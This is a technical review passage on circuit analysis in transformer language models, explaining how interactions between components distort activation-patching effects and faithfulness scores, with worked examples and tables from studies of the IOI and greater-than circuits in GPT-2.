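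Several standard parts of a transformer are nonlinear. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes three, including layer normalisation, where removing one component enlarges the contributions of the others, and attention, which multiplies queries by keys that can both depend on the same input. In the paper's example, an input of 3 gives a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting either one to zero reduces the product by 180, but so does setting both to zero, so the separate losses add up to twice the actual loss.

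The third source is the softmax function, which makes a head's attention weights sum to 1. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that hold the same information. If a researcher suppresses the attention score of one position, the softmax moves its weight to the other and the output stays the same. The output changes only if the researcher suppresses both scores. Edin and colleagues searched language models for such cases and found them on every input. In the cases they selected, suppressing the two largest scores together consistently had a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects.

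### How well the two measures agree

If the interaction were small everywhere, it would hardly matter whether researchers restored or corrupted components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by average NIE and by average PIE. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Model and task | Rank correlation of NIE and PIE |
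|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, subject-verb agreement | 0.996 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI with names swapped | 0.919 |
| GPT-2 small, gender bias | 0.603 |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 0.513 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI with ABC prompts | 0.509 |
| GPT-2 medium, IOI with ABC prompts | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 XL, greater-than | 0.10 |

The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small differ only in the corrupted prompt, so that choice must explain the drop from 0.919 to 0.509. Swapping names keeps the repetition that ABC prompts remove. Agreement is highest where the clean and corrupted prompts are most alike, as the curvature formula predicts. The low values in the larger GPT-2 models show that high agreement in GPT-2 small may not carry over to larger models.

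Researchers could keep the interaction small by choosing very similar prompts, but they would then miss part of the mechanism. With swapped names, none of the IOI circuit's four induction heads, which help to detect the repeated name, is among the top 26 heads by NIE. With ABC prompts, one of them ranks second. When names are only swapped, both prompts contain a repeated name, so the heads that detect the repetition contribute less to the difference between the two runs.

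### Many components at once

Faithfulness scores involve ablating many components together, which adds interactions among the ablated components themselves. Let Y(S) be the output when a set S is ablated in the clean run, and Y(∅) the output when nothing is. For two components A and B,

Y(∅) − Y(A, B) = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B)

The last term is the cross-interaction, which is the joint loss minus the two separate losses. It also equals the change in A's effect when B is ablated first. A positive value means each component matters more when the other is missing, as with redundant parts. The sign is reversed in the table of gates, where the experiment restored inputs instead of corrupting them.

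One example comes from GPT-2 small's greater-than task, in which the model completes a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated early MLPs by replacing their outputs with averages. Ablating MLP1 lowered the metric by 0.374 and ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The joint drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops by 0.216, or about a fifth of the joint drop. This difference is called the cross-interaction. For MLP0 and MLP1 it is −0.286, so the joint drop is smaller than the sum, as one would expect if MLP1 relies on MLP0's output.

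The theorem for any set S extends the formula for two components:

Y(∅) − Y(S) = (sum of NIE over the components in S) + (sum of xINT over all subsets of two or more)

The interaction term for a group of three components is what remains of their joint effect after subtracting their separate effects and the three pairwise interactions. Terms for larger groups are defined in the same way. Each natural indirect effect (NIE) can also be split into a pure indirect effect (PIE) and an interaction term (INT). The theorem is exact, but calculating every term is hard because a set of 26 heads has 325 pairs and more than 67 million subsets of two or more heads.

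The total can still be found without measuring every subset. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* lists a value for each of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, and the table sums these values by group. The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads detect the repeated name, and the S-inhibition heads steer attention away from it.

| Group | Heads | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | 4.48 | −4.28 | 0.20 |
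| Backup name movers | 8 | 1.07 | −0.62 | 0.45 |
| Negative name movers | 2 | −2.46 | 0.39 | −2.08 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 0.56 | 3.11 | 3.67 |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | −0.15 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Induction | 4 | 0.03 | 1.98 | 2.01 |
| Previous-token | 2 | −0.01 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| All groups | 26 | 3.51 | 2.15 | 5.66 |

When researchers restore components one at a time, the name movers appear to supply 122% of the endpoint gap of 3.68, and the S-inhibition heads 15%. When they corrupt components one at a time, the name movers appear to supply 5% and the S-inhibition heads 100%. Neither set of percentages can be used to divide the behaviour among the groups.

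This pattern fits what the heads do. A name mover's clean activation contains the answer "Mary", so restoring it raises the "Mary" logit even in a corrupted run. An S-inhibition head only directs the name movers' attention. Restoring it in a run on an ABC prompt does little, because the name movers can copy only names from that prompt, which normally include neither "Mary" nor "John". In the clean run, however, the name movers depend on the S-inhibition head.

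Ablating all 26 heads together lowers the logit difference by 4.75, which is 0.91 less than the sum of the separate NIEs. The joint effect is therefore the sum of 3.51 from the PIEs, 2.15 from the heads' individual interactions and −0.91 from all the cross-interactions among the heads. The −0.91 is a net total and may include much larger positive and negative terms that partly cancel.

### The IOI circuit and the rest of the model

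The theorem also applies to two large sets, a circuit and its complement. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated each set on 1,000 prompt pairs by inserting activations from the matched ABC prompt at every token position, and reported the resulting drops in the logit difference. The scores in the last column follow from these drops, with the empty circuit (all 144 heads ablated) as the lower baseline, but do not appear in their paper.

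| Heads left clean | Drop in logit difference | f |
|---|---|---|
| All 144 | 0 | 1 |
| The circuit's 26 | 1.44 | 0.61 |
| The other 118 | 4.75 | −0.29 |
| None | 3.68 | 0 |

The circuit's score is (3.68 − 1.44) / 3.68 = 0.61, and the complement's is (3.68 − 4.75) / 3.68 = −0.29. If the scores added up as shares of a whole, the complement's would be 0.39. It is negative because the complement on its own does worse than a model with every head ablated.

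Ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few unusual prompts do not explain the result. The 95% confidence intervals are also narrow compared with the difference between the two drops, which are 3.68 ± 0.15 and 4.75 ± 0.14.

The cross-interaction between the circuit and its complement is −2.52. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated. These heads therefore help the model in the first case and push it towards the wrong name in the second. The negative name movers cannot be causing that push, because they belong to the circuit and are ablated with it.

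A short derivation connects the two scores for any circuit C. Let G be the endpoint gap, and let D(C) and D(complement) be the drops from ablating each part. The circuit runs with its complement ablated, so

f(C) = 1 − D(complement) / G and f(complement) = 1 − D(C) / G

According to the theorem, G = D(C) + D(complement) + xINT. Adding the two scores and substituting gives

f(C) + f(complement) = 1 + xINT / G

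For IOI this is 1 − 2.52 / 3.68 = 0.32, which matches 0.61 − 0.29. The two scores add up to 1 only when the cross-interaction is zero. The identity holds for any type of ablation if the lower baseline is the empty circuit. The IOI values are ratios of average drops, not averages of per-prompt scores.

The score of 0.61 is also well below the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the same 26 heads. The choice of zero explains almost none of this gap, because the plain ratio here would be 0.60 if the full model's logit difference is close to the 3.56 they measured. The gap comes from ablating the complement, which lowered the logit difference by 0.46 in their experiment and by 1.44 in this one. They inserted averages over many ABC prompts instead of activations from a single prompt, and kept each circuit head only at particular token positions.

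Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) had earlier found the same reversal with edges instead of heads. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, they reported that knocking out the complete model had less impact than knocking out the circuit, for both IOI and greater-than. This happened when they inserted activations from a corrupted prompt, but not when they set activations to zero. They concluded that the effect of knocking out a circuit is not enough to judge its quality, because that effect is sensitive to artefacts of the dataset. The cross-interaction explains the reversal more specifically for IOI, but it also depends on the ablation, since the corrupted activations enter every term.

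The separate shares can also add up to less than the joint effect. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablates a group of heads that includes five induction heads, and measures how much of the model's ability to continue repeated text is lost. Ablating the whole group causes a far larger loss than the sum of the losses from ablating the five heads and the remaining heads separately. The paper attributes this to redundancy within the group.

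### Backup heads and other forms of compensation

Backup heads are the best-known source of such redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, they expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. The backup name movers are the eight heads with the largest direct effect after this knockout. The researchers guessed that these heads compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so rewards robustness, but they did not test this.

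Such heads are hard to find by testing components one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scores each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing scores 0.5. Ablating single heads in the intact model scored 0.603. Comparing each head's role before and after removing the name movers scored 0.941, but this method requires knowing in advance which heads to remove.

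Heads labelled "backup" do not all behave the same way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's effect with the name movers intact and again with them ablated. L10H2's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a backup. L11H2 went from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had almost the same effect in both conditions, with cross-interactions of at most 0.02.

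L10H7, a negative name mover, normally works against the right answer, with an effect of −1.25, but its effect was +0.27 once the name movers were gone. This change of 1.52 is larger than the combined change of about 1.06 in all eight backup heads. Much of the apparent backup may therefore come from L10H7 no longer working against the right answer, though these pairwise figures do not show how the effects combine when the name movers fail.

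MLPs can compensate in a similar way. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examines the last MLP layer of several models after ablating one attention head. In most of these models, the neurons that compensated most normally reduce the effect being measured, and they reduced it less after the ablation. In one example, the 1,000 neurons that compensated most accounted for only about half of the total change, and the rest was spread thinly across many others.

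Compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which other components restored about 70% of the lost effect. The original component still appears to matter, but only about a third as much as it would without compensation.

Not every circuit has an obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* checks for one directly in four models by deleting the edges of each selected circuit and running the same search on what is left. The circuits from the second search scored close to zero. This is good evidence against a second compact circuit that the same method could find. As the researchers acknowledge, it does not rule out a backup spread over many edges or one that a different search objective would reveal.

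### Compiled models have little interaction

To test circuit-finding methods, researchers need models whose true circuits they know. They often get these models from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 129 Tracr programs in the repository of InterpBench, a benchmark for interpretability methods. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the component changed the output.

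This is because the Tracr compiler stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Changing one component therefore affects only the operations that use its output. Components can interact only if one of these operations also uses something else that the corruption changes, for example when it compares two counts.

A method that scores components one at a time can do well on such models because the separate effects do add up. Success on these models is little evidence that the method will work on IOI in GPT-2, where the effects do not add up. Consistent with this, Shi and colleagues found that both of their compiled circuits passed all three of their strictest tests, while the IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three. The tests check whether the circuit matches the model, whether the complement can no longer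 do the task, and whether every edge is needed.

The finding applies directly to compiled programs, but most InterpBench models were only trained to imitate them. *InterpBench* (2024) describes 85 such Tracr-based transformers, which have more attention heads than the compiled ones so that some heads could lie outside the circuit. Their weights are more realistic, and their interactions could differ. However, training continued until swapping activations between inputs had the same effect on the answer as in the original program. Two of the four runs that define the interaction are swaps of this kind, and the other two are ordinary runs. The trained models should therefore have most of the programs' additivity, at least in their final answers. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds eight more test cases built this way.

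### Whether to remove the interaction

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue against subtracting the interaction and ranking components by PIE alone, because each measure misses different heads. The four backup heads that behave like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE. The nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads all rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only one does by PIE, in 19th place, because almost all of their effect is interaction. Subtracting the interaction would therefore remove the part of the circuit that detects the repeated name.

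They propose to report the interaction term instead, following Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that medical researchers often treat such terms as a nuisance although they can carry useful information. In the IOI circuit, a large PIE with a negative INT mostly marks name movers and similar heads, which other parts can partly replace. A PIE near zero with a positive INT marks heads that work only through others. A large interaction is also a sign that a ranking depends on the choice of prompts and that testing components one at a time may miss some.

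Edin and colleagues say that whether to measure the joint or separate effects of interacting parts depends on the causal question. If a change would affect all of the parts, the joint effect is relevant, and otherwise the separate effect is. Their search method is designed to estimate the effect of suppressing several attention scores together, and they admit that it assumes a change would affect all the interacting parts.

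The sign of a head's INT is not enough to identify its role, since the negative name movers and the heads that detect repetition both have a positive INT. These two types differ in their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads, which are negative for all 36 pairs with a repetition-detecting head and positive for all eight pairs with a negative name mover. Averages can also hide variation. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the PIE's standard deviation across prompts is larger than its mean. The researchers could match these patterns to functions only because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do, partly by knocking out whole groups. The researchers caution that where a function is spread across many components, the interactions would be mixtures and much harder to interpret.

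## Measured response curves between the corrupted and the clean run

Interactions depend on how curved the model's response is. Researchers can measure this curvature by moving activations from one run to the other in small steps and plotting the output against the fraction of the distance moved. Papers on circuits more often plot f against the number of edges or heads kept clean, with each step restoring some components completely and leaving the rest corrupted. Either curve can bend while the other is straight, so the shape of each has to be measured separately.

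### Moving activations from one prompt to another

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts and recorded the residual stream after the first layer at the last token. Call the two activations A and B. They ran the model on the first prompt but replaced A with a blend,

A + α(B − A),

at 50 evenly spaced values of α between 0 and 1. At each value they measured how far the final layer's activation had moved from its original value. If the model responded linearly, this distance would grow in proportion to α.

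One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very", which the model continues with "quiet", and the same sentence ending in "was in", which it continues with "a". For three such pairs in Qwen2-0.5B, the curve was flat at first, rose sharply and then flattened again. For three pairs with similar meanings, such as sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. Within a region, the activation can change a lot with little effect on the output, which changes quickly at the boundary.

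For the dissimilar pairs, they also plotted the logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions, scaled to run from 0 to 1. It changed in much the same way as the distance. Of their measurements, this is the most similar to f, which is also usually computed from a logit difference.

Clean and corrupted prompts in circuit research are nearly identical in wording but call for different answers. One of the dissimilar pairs consists of "And then she picked up the phone to call her" (top prediction "mom") and the same sentence ending in "him" (top prediction a full stop). Changing that one pronoun produced a jump, so a small edit to the prompt does not guarantee a straight response curve.

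To check whether the pattern was general, Janiak and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books and ran them through Qwen2 and OLMo models with up to 7 billion parameters. The median curve was steeper in larger models. In OLMo models, it was nearly straight with random weights and steepened during training. This setup is less like a circuit experiment because it changes only the last position. At α = 1, the model has B at the last position but the first prompt's activations everywhere else, so its state doesn't match a run of either prompt.

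Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, looked for the source of the flat parts in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus became flatter and the jump sharper when there were more layers between where they inserted the blend and where they read the result. Fixing each layer's MLP output at its average over all the blends removed the plateaus completely, while fixing the attention outputs in the same way had little effect. A version of the model without layer normalisation gave almost the same curves as the original. Some prompt pairs gave fairly straight curves in this model as well.

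If the jump builds up over many layers, the response to a component near the output should be straighter than the response to an early one. Consistent with this, Janiak and colleagues found smoother curves in Qwen2-1.5B when they inserted the blend after the seventh layer instead of the first, though the curves still had a clear jump near the middle.

Plateaus also appear when a real activation is moved in a random direction instead of towards another prompt's activation. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in their *Interim research report*, rotated activations in GPT-2 small in random directions and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's whole output distribution before and after. The divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau.

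Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, extended the rotation experiment to six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-9B. Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as the exception among the model families they tried but gave no details, so the disagreement could come from the version of Gemma or from the method. Heimersheim co-wrote all four of these studies, so replication by an unconnected group would make the finding more secure.

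### What half the signal scores

Suppose that a response curve has the flat–steep–flat shape and follows

f(α) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(α − c)))

where α is the fraction of the way from the corrupted to the clean activation, and c is the point where the curve is steepest. The formula is invented, but it shows what such a shape does to the score.

| Response | f at α = 0.4 | f at α = 0.5 | f at α = 0.6 |
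|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Steepest at 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Steepest at 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Steepest at 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

A circuit that restores half the signal can score 0.12, 0.50 or 0.88, depending on where the jump occurs. When the jump is in the middle, f climbs from 0.15 to 0.85 over only 17% of the path, so two circuits with very different scores may restore similar amounts of the signal. Near the top of the scale, large differences in restored signal barely change the score. A circuit that restores 70% of the signal scores 0.98, so a circuit that scores near 1 may still omit much of the signal.

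Real circuits do not travel along this path. They restore some components fully and others not at all, which generally puts the residual stream somewhere off the straight line between the two runs. The response there can be different. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared pushes in a single direction with pushes in a mixture of two. Their directions came from matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", much like clean and corrupted prompts. They defined the end of the plateau as the angle at which the effect passes a fixed threshold, and modelled the effect of a push with components v₁ and v₂ as a function of

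w₁|v₁|ᵖ + w₂|v₂|ᵖ

where the weights w say how sensitive the model is to each direction. If p = 2 and the weights are equal, only the overall size of the push matters. They measured p of about 2.3. With equal weights, that means an even mixture has to be about 5% larger than a push in one direction to reach the threshold. The effect is small, but it shows that the same amount of change can have different effects depending on its composition.

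Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found a larger difference. They built artificial activations from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to break activations into a few active parts each. Unlike real activations, these did not have plateaus around them. A circuit run also produces activations that no prompt would produce, so those activations may lack plateaus too.

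Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran an experiment closer to circuit research, in which they gradually moved the activations of six IOI heads. However, they tracked only the interaction, which is the difference between a head's effects in the clean and corrupted runs. It grew in a roughly straight line, which could happen if both responses are straight or if both bend by the same amount.

These experiments give good reason to doubt that f is proportional to the amount of signal restored. However, none of them scored a circuit, so they do not measure how far any published score departs from proportionality.

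### Integrated gradients in the search for a circuit

Curved responses also cause errors in EAP, the circuit-search method that relies on the slope at the clean input. Suppose the metric is 2x − x², where x is the state of an edge, from 0 (corrupted) to 1 (clean). Corrupting the edge lowers the metric from 1 to 0. But the slope is 2 − 2x, which is 0 at the clean input, so EAP would estimate that the edge has no effect.

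EAP-IG borrows its remedy from integrated gradients, a technique for measuring how much each input contributes to an output. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, adding up the slope along the whole path gives the exact change between its ends. EAP-IG approximates that sum with m blends of the corrupted and clean inputs:

score of edge (u, v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(blend k)

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the clean and corrupted outputs of component u, ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of component v, and blend k is k/m of the way from the corrupted to the clean input. With m = 5, the slopes in the example are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. Their average, 0.8, is closer to the true change of 1 than EAP's estimate of 0.

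Even with unlimited blends, the score would only approximate the effect of corrupting a single edge, because blending the inputs changes every activation in the model at once. Marks and colleagues instead blend each component's activations, which takes more computation. Hanna and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well.

A few blends are enough in practice. Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 on three tasks. With two, the greater-than circuits were unfaithful, but every larger number they tried gave similar, high faithfulness. They also tried averaging only the gradients on the clean and the fully corrupted input. EAP-IG beat this method on just one of six tasks, subject-verb agreement.

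In the example with 2x − x², the end slopes are 2 and 0, and their average is exactly right. On the S-shaped curve with its jump in the middle, both end slopes are about 0.001, so averaging them would miss almost the entire effect, while five blends would recover 86% of it. The simple method's success suggests that either the relevant responses were not flat at both ends, or a search can succeed with poor estimates.

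There is evidence that poor estimates are good enough. EAP-IG's estimates were not consistently closer than EAP's to the effects measured by patching each edge, and both methods' errors were much larger than the difference between the methods. But EAP-IG's scores correlated better with the measured effects and matched them better on which edges rank in roughly the top 50. Hanna and colleagues also suggest that clean and corrupted activations in their tasks may be close together, which would make the path between them short and the blends less important.

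Averaging gradients improves the choice of edges but does not change the scale of f, because f is computed by running the finished circuit. On the curve that is steepest at 0.6, EAP-IG could correctly rank an edge as important, but a circuit that restored half the signal would still score 0.12.

### Adding components to the circuit

A curve of f against circuit size can bend even when every response is linear. Suppose three heads that do not interact add 3, 2 and −1 to a logit difference that starts at 0, so the full model has 4. If a search adds them in order of absolute size, f goes from 0.75 to 1.25 and then down to 1.00. The curve rises steeply at first because the search adds the strongest head first, and falls at the end because the last head lowers the logit difference.

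Hanna and colleagues also pick edges one at a time by absolute score, deliberately including those that lower the metric. They measured f for circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and up to 2,000 when no smaller circuit was faithful. For IOI, circuits based on actual patching quickly rose above 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6. For subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because they lacked the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP. The 100-edge and 200-edge circuits were empty once the researchers removed edges that led nowhere. The threshold in this curve comes from a missing connection and would occur however smoothly the model responded to small changes.

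The baselines that Hanna and colleagues report make the height of these curves easier to interpret. The last column, calculated from those baselines, gives the score of a circuit with no average preference between right and wrong answers.

| Task | Metric | Corrupted run | Full model | f with no preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | logits | 0.03 | 3.80 | −0.01 |
| Gender bias | logits | −3.22 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
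| Capital cities | logits | −6.72 | 6.12 | 0.52 |
| Greater-than | probabilities | −0.46 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Subject-verb agreement | probabilities | −0.16 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Hypernyms | probabilities | −0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

For gender bias, circuits from both EAP and EAP-IG scored over 0.8. On this task, a score of exactly 0.8 corresponds to a logit difference of only 0.06, against 0.88 for the full model. The usual passing score of 0.85 corresponds to 0.27, or 30% of the full model's value. Most of the rise along this curve comes from undoing the strong opposite preference that the corrupted prompt creates. In IOI, by contrast, a circuit that scores 0.8 has about 80% of the full model's logit difference.

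Shi and colleagues removed edges from published circuits, starting with those whose individual removal mattered least. They could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit without changing faithfulness much. For IOI, removing more edges sometimes brought the circuit closer to the full model, so the curve was not monotonic. They took this as a sign of complex mechanisms such as the negative name movers, which fits the example with three heads.

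However, their measure is the distance from the full model's output, not f. That distance can shrink and then grow while f moves in only one direction, as it would if f fell steadily from 1.2 through 1.0 to 0.8. The published IOI curve therefore shows that the match with the full model rises and falls, but not that f does.

The order in which edges are added matters at least as much as their number. Shi and colleagues also built random circuits by adding random paths from the input to the output until they reached a chosen size. The published IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that had 90% of the size of the whole model. A plausible reason is that most random circuits lack something essential. If a task needed 20 particular edges and a random circuit included each one independently with 90% probability, it would contain all 20 only about 12%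 of the time. If edges were added at random, the score would therefore stay poor until the circuit included almost the whole model, whereas a good search reaches a high score with a small fraction of the edges.

### Logit difference, probability and KL divergence

The measured shape of either curve also depends on the output metric. As in the tanh example, probabilities compress differences between confident answers. Zhang and Nanda (2024) compared metrics for activation patching, and Hanna and colleagues cite such work for the finding that a probability difference can hide components that work against the right answer. Lowering a logit by 2 takes a probability from 50% to 12%, but from 1% only to 0.14%. In a corrupted run the right answer is often already improbable, so a component that works against it may seem to do nothing.

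KL divergence covers every token in the vocabulary, so researchers can use it for any task without choosing a right and a wrong answer. It is 0 when the two output distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is useless for plain EAP because the clean run's divergence from itself is at its minimum, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG can use it because its blended inputs have nonzero gradients.

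Hanna and colleagues compared the logit difference and KL divergence in their searches. For IOI, EAP-IG gave weak results with the logit difference but not with KL divergence. For hypernyms, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit by 2,000 edges, although circuits based on actual patching effects did not perform as well. The researchers treat the hypernym result with caution, since the circuit might score highly by leaving out important components that lower the metric.

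These comparisons vary the metric that guides the search but compute f with the same metric throughout. They show that the choice of search metric affects which circuit the search finds. Measuring how much a fixed circuit's score changes from logits to probabilities would require scoring that circuit under both, which these comparisons do not do.

KL divergence can also exaggerate a plateau. If two answers start out equally likely and the logit difference rises linearly from 0 to 4, the divergence reaches only 9% of its final value a quarter of the way along and 33% halfway. This could explain some of the flatness that Heimersheim and Mendel saw up to 40°. It cannot explain all of the evidence, because artificial activations did not show the same flat start under the same metric, and Janiak and colleagues also found the jump in logit differences. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim likewise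 report that their results hold whether they use the distance between activations, the angle between them or the KL divergence of the outputs.

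## Reported scores above one and below zero, and their causes

Published faithfulness scores include 3.48 and −1.57, and some single prompts have scored above 100. Two forms of the formula show exactly when a score leaves the range from 0 to 1. As before, L is the lower baseline, F is the full model's metric and m(C) is the circuit's:

f = (m(C) − L) / (F − L)

f − 1 = (m(C) − F) / (F − L)

If the endpoint gap F − L is positive, f is above 1 exactly when the circuit's metric is higher than the full model's. Researchers usually obtain the circuit's metric by ablating the complement in a clean run, so a score above 1 means this ablation raised the metric. A score below 0 means the circuit does worse than the lower baseline. If that baseline is the empty circuit, keeping the circuit's components clean was worse than keeping none of them clean. This happened with the complement of the IOI circuit,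 which scored −0.29.

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) gives the same two conditions and describes a circuit that scores above 1 as outperforming the full model. That description holds only when the gap is positive, meaning that the model does better on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one. If the gap is negative, both conditions reverse.

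| Score | Positive gap | Negative gap |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Circuit's metric is above the full model's | Circuit's metric is below the full model's |
| Below 0 | Circuit's metric is below the lower baseline | Circuit's metric is above the lower baseline |

The smaller the gap, the further out of range a score can go. A circuit that exceeds the full model by 0.2 scores 1.05 if the gap is 4, and 2 if the gap is 0.2. A smaller gap also magnifies measurement errors. If each of the three outputs is off by at most r, and r is small compared with the gap, the error in f is at most about 2r/|F − L| for a score between 0 and 1. This limit grows as scores move further out of range, because errors in the baselines then count for more. It is f times as large for a score above 1, and 1 − f times as large for a score below 0.

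### What an overshoot says about the missing parts

When the gap is positive, the simplest explanation for a score above 1 is that the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. But whether the score exceeds 1 depends only on the net effect of everything outside the circuit, so a circuit can score above 1 even if no single component outside it works against the right answer.

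The model's final normalisation can push a score above one. Suppose the final vector has a part of size 4 that points towards the correct answer and an unrelated part of size 3 at right angles to it. The vector's total size is 5, and the model divides by this, so the part that supports the answer becomes 0.8. If the circuit omits the component that wrote the unrelated part, and the ablation sets that component to zero, the total size falls to 4 and the supporting part rises to 1. With a lower baseline of 0, the circuit scores 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. The omitted component contributed nothing for or against the answer, but it increased the total size and so reduced the other components' contributions after normalisation.

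A score above 1 is evidence that the circuit is missing something. Researchers can't tell what is missing from the score alone, but they can narrow it down by restoring the missing components and checking whether the score falls towards 1.

### The IOI circuit with its edges ablated

Wang and colleagues specified the edges of their IOI circuit, but tested it by ablating whole attention heads. In 2024, Miller and colleagues instead ablated every edge outside the circuit, and kept the circuit's edges only at the token positions that Wang and colleagues had specified. The median score across prompts was then well over 100%. They found this result concerning because this version of the test best represents the original hypothesis.

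The score is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's. GPT-2 small gives the correct name the higher logit on 99.3% of IOI prompts, so the denominator is almost always positive. A few tiny denominators could distort a mean but would hardly move a median. The median above one therefore means that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model does on at least about half of the prompts. Under this ablation, the edges outside the circuit have a net negative effect that the circuit does not account for.

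The overshoot depends on the ablation as well as on the circuit. Miller and colleagues got lower scores when they ignored token positions, and also when they took replacement activations from single prompts instead of averaging over many. They found that the score rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average when they ablated whole heads. Miller and colleagues argue that scores above 100% would have made the original researchers much less confident in the circuit, and might have led them to include different edges.

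The most extreme scores, in the tens of thousands of percent, occurred on a few prompts with whole heads ablated and need a different explanation. The full model's logit difference on those prompts was very likely close to zero. A score of 20,000% means that the circuit's logit difference is 200 times the full model's. A circuit with an ordinary logit difference of 3 would get that score if the full model's were 0.015. If the full model had its average logit difference of 3.56, the circuit would need a logit difference of 712, which is not credible.

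The circuit and the model do differ on such a prompt, since the circuit strongly favours one answer and the model does not. However, the difference is only about 3 logits, and the factor of 200 comes from the small denominator. If the full model's logit difference were 0.03 instead of 0.015, the score would halve, although the outputs would be practically the same.

Miller and colleagues interpret a negative score as meaning that the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit. This is correct when the full model prefers the right name. On the remaining 0.7% of prompts, the full model prefers the wrong name, so the denominator is negative and a circuit that prefers the right name gets a negative score. For example, if the full model has a logit difference of −0.5 and the circuit has 3, the score is −600%. For the plain ratio, a negative score means only that the circuit and the model prefer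 different names.

Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned a range of up to 50%, so the circuit also fails to match the model on many prompts that aren't outliers. Miller and colleagues suggest that the circuit's average score may be good partly because very high and very low scores offset each other.

### Garden-path circuits

The scores of 3.48 and 0.20 that Hanna and Mueller report come from circuits for sentences with a temporary ambiguity. The circuit that scored 3.48 was for sentences such as "After the politician signed the bill". Here "the bill" may be the object of "signed", which makes a comma a natural continuation, or the subject of the next clause, which calls for "was". Readers tend to adopt the first reading, called the garden path, and later have to give it up. The circuit that scored 0.20 was for sentences such as "The guitarist knew the song", where "the song"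 can be the object of "knew" or the subject of a new clause.

The nodes of these circuits are features from sparse autoencoders instead of heads or MLPs. Hanna and Mueller kept every feature whose estimated effect was larger than 0.1 in magnitude, which left 65 features in the first circuit and 155 in the second. When they calculated the scores, they also included all features from the embeddings and the first layer, so each score applies to a larger set of features than the one they interpreted. The lower baseline was the empty circuit, with every feature set to zero.

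They ran the same analysis on a larger model, Gemma-2-2b, with a threshold of 0.12.

| Model | "signed the bill" | "knew the song" |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 3.48 (65 features) | 0.20 (155 features) |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.23 (182 features) | 0.07 (179 features) |

The same type of sentence produced a large overshoot in one model and a large shortfall in the other, so the sentence type alone does not explain the overshoot.

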